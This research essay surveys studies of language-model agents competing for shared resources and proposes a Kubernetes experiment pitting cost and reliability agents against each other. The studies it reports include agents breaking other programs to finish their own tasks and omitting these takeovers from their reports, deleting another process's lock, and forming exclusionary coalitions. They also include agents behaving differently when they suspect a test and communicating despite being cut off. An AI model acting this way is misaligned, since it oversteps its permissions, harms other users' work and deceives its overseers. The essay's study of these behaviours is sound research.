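These 60 trials all repeat one conflict between the same two agents at the same hour. The setup also favoured agreement. Each agent had a tool that calculated the least harmful concession, and the cost agent was told that it would not be considered in future if ten rounds passed without a deal.

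### Radio networks and a shared reserve

Researchers working on radio networks have run similar negotiations. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025), two agents divide bandwidth and processing power between a service that tolerates delays of 50 milliseconds and one that tolerates only 10. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) reproduces talks between an agent that saves energy and an agent that keeps delays short. In *Agoran* (2025), three agents with different priorities, helped by a mediator, reached agreement within one round in every phase of the test. But the agreed settings always met every service's requirements, so the agents were only disagreeing about how to divide what was left over.

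A group of agents can also fail when a workable arrangement exists. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model draw electricity from a simulated shared reserve that slowly refilled. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply running, and the agents could not communicate.

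All three models preserved the reserve as long as demand stayed within its fastest rate of renewal. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace, and they depleted it. The researchers calculated separately that even purely self-interested agents would have preserved it if they had given enough weight to later rounds. This calculation was needed to tell whether the agents were short-sighted or the task was impossible.

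### Taking a resource that is in use

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with real software. In each of its 268 cases, an agent's new task needs something that a running program already holds, such as a lock, a network port or a graphics processor. The agent has enough privileges to stop the other program, but nobody has given it permission to do so.

Across 17 models, the agent completed its own task and left the other program broken in 44.5% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate in any setup, at 25.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max the highest, at 61.2%. The rate was 54.5% when the other program held a lock, 46.5% when a quota was full, and 13.9% when sharing would only have slowed both tasks down.

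Most of this interference was deliberate. The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in about two-thirds of those they chose to interfere anyway. An instruction to avoid affecting existing work lowered the overall interference rate only to 38.2%. When agents took over a resource, they mentioned neither the conflict nor the takeover in their final message in 31.9% of the runs that the researchers audited.

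Some of these cases are goal conflicts, but others are only interference, because the new task would have succeeded once the other program released the resource. The other program was also ordinary software that couldn't object or retaliate, so the benchmark measures how an agent treats an obstacle but leaves out how a second agent would respond.

### Nearly on a live cluster

*Conflict-Aware Autonomous Resource Orchestration for 5G Edge Slicing Using Multi-Agent Systems* (Prediger, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) used a real Kubernetes cluster. Police, fire and ambulance services competed for 35 megabits per second of bandwidth and 0.8 processor cores, with an auction every 30 seconds. The researchers repeated the 15-minute run 30 times. Raising a service's priority usually changed its bandwidth within one auction round. The ambulance service received the highest priority but ended with the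 lowest average video quality. Its priority rose only in the last third of the run, and it was still competing with the police for part of that time.

However, the bidders in this experiment were ordinary programs, and a language model only translated messages, such as a fire report, into priorities. *Agentic-Kube* (2026) uses separate agents for cost, fault tolerance and machine use in Kubernetes scheduling. But these agents are trained by reinforcement learning and aren't language models, and the system merges their preferences before it acts.

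None of these experiments let language-model agents with opposed goals change a live cluster directly. Someone may have run such experiments without publishing them, or published them somewhere obscure, but they are at least rare.

### What a cluster makes easy to measure

An engineer can write a cluster goal as a condition that a program can check, such as "at least six pods are ready" or "spending is at most 40 cents an hour". A program can also check in advance whether two such goals are compatible. For example, there are only 286 ways to place up to ten identical pods on three nodes, so the program can try them all.

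The API server can log each request and the account that sent it, so a few lines of code can count how often one agent undoes another's work. Xie and colleagues needed a second language model to judge whether an agent had interfered on purpose, and it did well in their manual check of 50 cases. With a log of writes, a model is needed only to judge intentions.

The most useful feature of a cluster is probably that it allows a baseline, since a researcher can replace either agent with a simple controller that has the same target and no strategy. If two controllers alternate between 4 and 6 pods and two agents do the same, the agents' reasoning has added little. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) provides a precedent by running the same game about a common resource with rule-based agents and with language models.

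### What controllers leave out

Unlike controllers, recent models negotiate, and they do it without being told how. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents separate programs to rebuild and one shared machine to run their code on. Each agent had its own deadline, normally 25 minutes, and 1,000 credits to bid for time on the machine. The agents could also send private messages.

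The instructions made bids the main basis for allocating time, but newer models also made their own arrangements. Claude Opus 5 agents traded favours in 19% of rounds and formed coalitions in 14%. One agent kept an earlier deal to its own disadvantage, explaining that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Some coalitions excluded other agents with similar needs. GLM-5.3 agents formed coalitions in 27% of rounds when they had memory and in none when they didn't. Smaller, cheaper models formed no coalitions.

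Kumar and colleagues have not established whether these deals helped the group as a whole, but they warn that an allocation rule may lose its guarantees once agents can remember and talk privately. A lease or an arbiter that works for controllers could fail in the same way if two agents agree to keep a third from getting a turn. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of an agent that planned this while competing with two others for graphics processors. It worked out how an alliance with one of them would leave no cheap hours for the other.

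Agents can also predict each other. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested agents that wanted the same destination on a map. Each had to name a winner without discussing it. For five of the seven models, pairs running the same model agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and the best model reached 99%. Two controllers with the same tie-break rule would always agree, but somebody has to write that rule first. *MPAC* (2026) describes two Claude agents, one responsible for security and the other for code quality, that separately concluded the security fix should go first.

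All this is a good reason not to use controllers as stand-ins for agents, but a weaker objection to using a cluster, because agents can negotiate there too and the controllers only serve as a comparison. The log of writes won't contain the agents' promises and lies, so a researcher would have to record messages as well. Blocking messages may not stop the agents from communicating. Kumar and colleagues recount an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, supposedly cut off from one another, posted messages in a shared store of software packages. In a cluster, two agents could leave each other notes in the annotations on a Deployment.

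A harder problem is that an agent, unlike a controller with a target of six pods, may reinterpret its task and behave differently in a test than in production. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83.3% of trials under the default instructions and in 16.7% when the instructions called the situation a game. The published spreads are consistent with only six trials per setting, and the model is old, but the difference is large. One agent in Kumar and colleagues' experiment reasoned that it was in a "negotiation exercise" and considered what the graders would check.

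A precise target makes this problem measurable, though it doesn't remove it. The researcher can keep the target the same, word the instructions in several ways, and check whether the agents' behaviour changes. The cluster should also look like a working system, with real traffic and minor faults.

The last objection is that the Kubernetes API server can refuse a write whatever the agent thinks of the rule, while many things that agents share, such as a document or a team's budget, have no such check. Success in a cluster may therefore be weak evidence of how agents would behave when sharing those things. A researcher can partly answer this by switching the checks off, or by giving agents the right to override them. Xie and colleagues' lock cases suggest that this matters. One agent found another process's lock on a code repository, wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", and deleted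 it. In a cluster, an agent with broad permissions could delete a Lease object just as easily, or change the admission policy that had refused its request.

### An illustrative experiment

Suppose a cost agent and a reliability agent manage the checkout service of an online shop. The numbers are invented. The service receives 400 requests a second, each pod can handle 100, and each pod costs 10 cents an hour. The scheduler spreads the pods evenly over three nodes.

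The reliability agent must make sure the service can still handle all its traffic if any one node fails. That takes six pods, two on each of three nodes, because the service needs four pods left after losing a node. In the compatible version, the cost agent's budget is 80 cents an hour, which pays for up to eight pods, so six, seven or eight pods satisfy both agents. In the incompatible version, the budget is 40 cents an hour, which pays for only four.

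| Pods | Cost per hour | Over the 40-cent budget by | Traffic handled after losing the fullest node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 cents | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 50 cents | 25% | 75% |
| 6 | 60 cents | 50% | 100% |

A compromise of five pods, halfway between the two targets, meets neither. Whether it is still a good choice depends on how much the shop would lose if a node failed, and neither target includes that loss.

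The researcher has to decide in advance what the agents may change. If one agent found a setting that doubled each pod's capacity, three pods would meet both agents' goals for 30 cents an hour. That would be good for the shop, but it would ruin the test because the goals would no longer conflict.

Each version would run under five arrangements:

- **No rule:** both agents may change the number of pods.
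- **Ownership:** the reliability agent owns the field, and the cost agent's changes fail unless it forces them.
- **Lease:** the agents take ten-minute turns.
- **Admission limits:** the API server accepts any number from 4 to 10.
- **Arbiter:** the agents submit proposals with scores, and a separate program sets the number.

The lease should expire by itself, because models often fail at closing steps such as releasing a lock or handing work over. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 tasks with conflicting information or claims, and even the leading models failed more than 58% of these steps. Every task had a solution, so the failures came from poor coordination, not incompatible goals.

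The same tests would be run with four pairings: two agents, two simple controllers, and an agent with a controller, tried both ways round. All of them would act every five minutes, since otherwise the controllers' speed would distort the comparison. An agent that considers its task finished would have to check again at its next turn. Two versions, five arrangements and four pairings make 40 combinations. Running each combination 20 times, for an hour each time, would take a little over three days on ten small clusters.

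The researcher would record five measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Reversals per hour | Changes that move a setting back to, or past, its value before the other side's last change |
| Time to settle | Minutes until the last change, if at least 30 quiet minutes follow |
| How far each goal is met | Share of the hour in which the target holds, and the average shortfall when it doesn't |
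| Forced writes | Changes that override an owner, a lease or a limit, including changes to the rule itself |
| Conflicts reported to a person | Share of runs in which an agent reports that the targets clash, and whether it does so before acting |

A test needs more than one measure, because a run may settle quickly only because the cost agent has given up. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, agents near their deadlines sometimes stopped bidding, which reduced competition but did not help with their tasks. The test should also record when an agent reports a conflict. In *ClashBench*, 65.6% of the agents' runs that reported a conflict also included interference before the user could decide.

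### Which results would count

The controllers' results are easy to predict. Suppose that, in the incompatible version, the cost controller lowers the number to 4 whenever it is higher, the reliability controller raises it to 6 whenever it is lower, and they check alternately. With no rule, they make about 24 reversals an hour, and each goal is met about half the time. The admission limits change nothing, because they allow both 4 and 6. Ten-minute turns reduce the reversals to about six an hour. Ownership stops the reversals, but the cost controller never meets its budget.

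If the five arrangements ranked in roughly the same order for agents as for controllers, that would support applying lessons from controllers to agents, even if the exact numbers differed. Engineers could then use cheap tests with controllers to rule out bad arrangements before trying them on agents.

The strongest evidence against it would be a remedy that works for controllers but fails for agents. For example, the cost agent might respond to the ownership rule by forcing its changes or editing the rule. Even if none of 20 runs included a forced write, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, so detecting a rare but serious override would take many more runs.

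Agents could also do better than controllers by reporting the clash to a person and leaving the number alone, even with no rule in place. That would be welcome, but it would still count against the analogy, because no one could have predicted it from the controllers' results.

The compatible version is a more informative test if it starts with 10 pods. With no rule, the cost controller reduces the number to 8 and both controllers stop. If the reliability controller owns the setting, the number stays at 10, because that controller is satisfied and the cost controller isn't allowed to change it. A reliability agent could agree to a request for fewer pods. If agents regularly did so, ownership would restrict them less than it restricts controllers.

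The mixed pairs would help explain any difference. If an agent forced its changes as often against a controller as against another agent, the cause would probably be how it treats obstacles. If it did so only against another agent, the cause would more likely be what it expected of that agent.

### AIOpsLab as a starting point

AIOpsLab, the set of cluster faults that Lyu and colleagues adapted, already provides much of what such a test needs. Its central program, the orchestrator, installs a working application on Kubernetes, sends it traffic and introduces a fault (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, *AIOpsLab*, 2025). One of the applications is a social network made of 28 services. The orchestrator gives an agent access to logs, measurements and a command line, and records the agent's actions and the resulting states. For repair tasks, the orchestrator can check the health of the whole system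 as well as the part that was faulty. Connecting a new agent takes fewer than 100 lines of code.

But each AIOpsLab session gives one agent one problem with one expected outcome. The experiment above needs two agents in one running application, two separate scores and no single right answer. It also needs prices, which matter little when the only task is to repair a fault. AIOpsLab's tasks never compete for the same object, so the researcher would have to write the second agent's task, as Lyu and colleagues did.

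The researcher would also have to give each agent its own account. In AIOpsLab, agents act through the orchestrator's privileged access, so without separate accounts the API server couldn't reliably tell their writes apart or give them different permissions. Lyu and colleagues' single-node cluster would also be too small, because the reliability target depends on losing one node out of three.

*SREGym* (2026), a newer test environment, may be a better base. Clark, Su and colleagues, who introduced it, criticise AIOpsLab for splitting each incident into separate tasks and for introducing one fault into an otherwise quiet system. *SREGym* has 90 problems on live Kubernetes systems, with unrelated disturbances in the background, and gives agents direct access to the Kubernetes API if they need it. The researcher would still have to add the second agent and its goal. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) adds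 sustained operation with overlapping faults and calculates its scores from recorded system data.

The best method in *SRE-Marathon* scored only 41.3 out of 100, and the agents in *SREGym* repaired between 40% and 79% of the problems, depending on the agent and model. An agent that can't keep a service healthy by itself would also miss its target in a conflict, and the two failures might look alike in the log. So each agent should first run alone, with the same target and traffic, and enter the paired test only if it reliably reaches that target.
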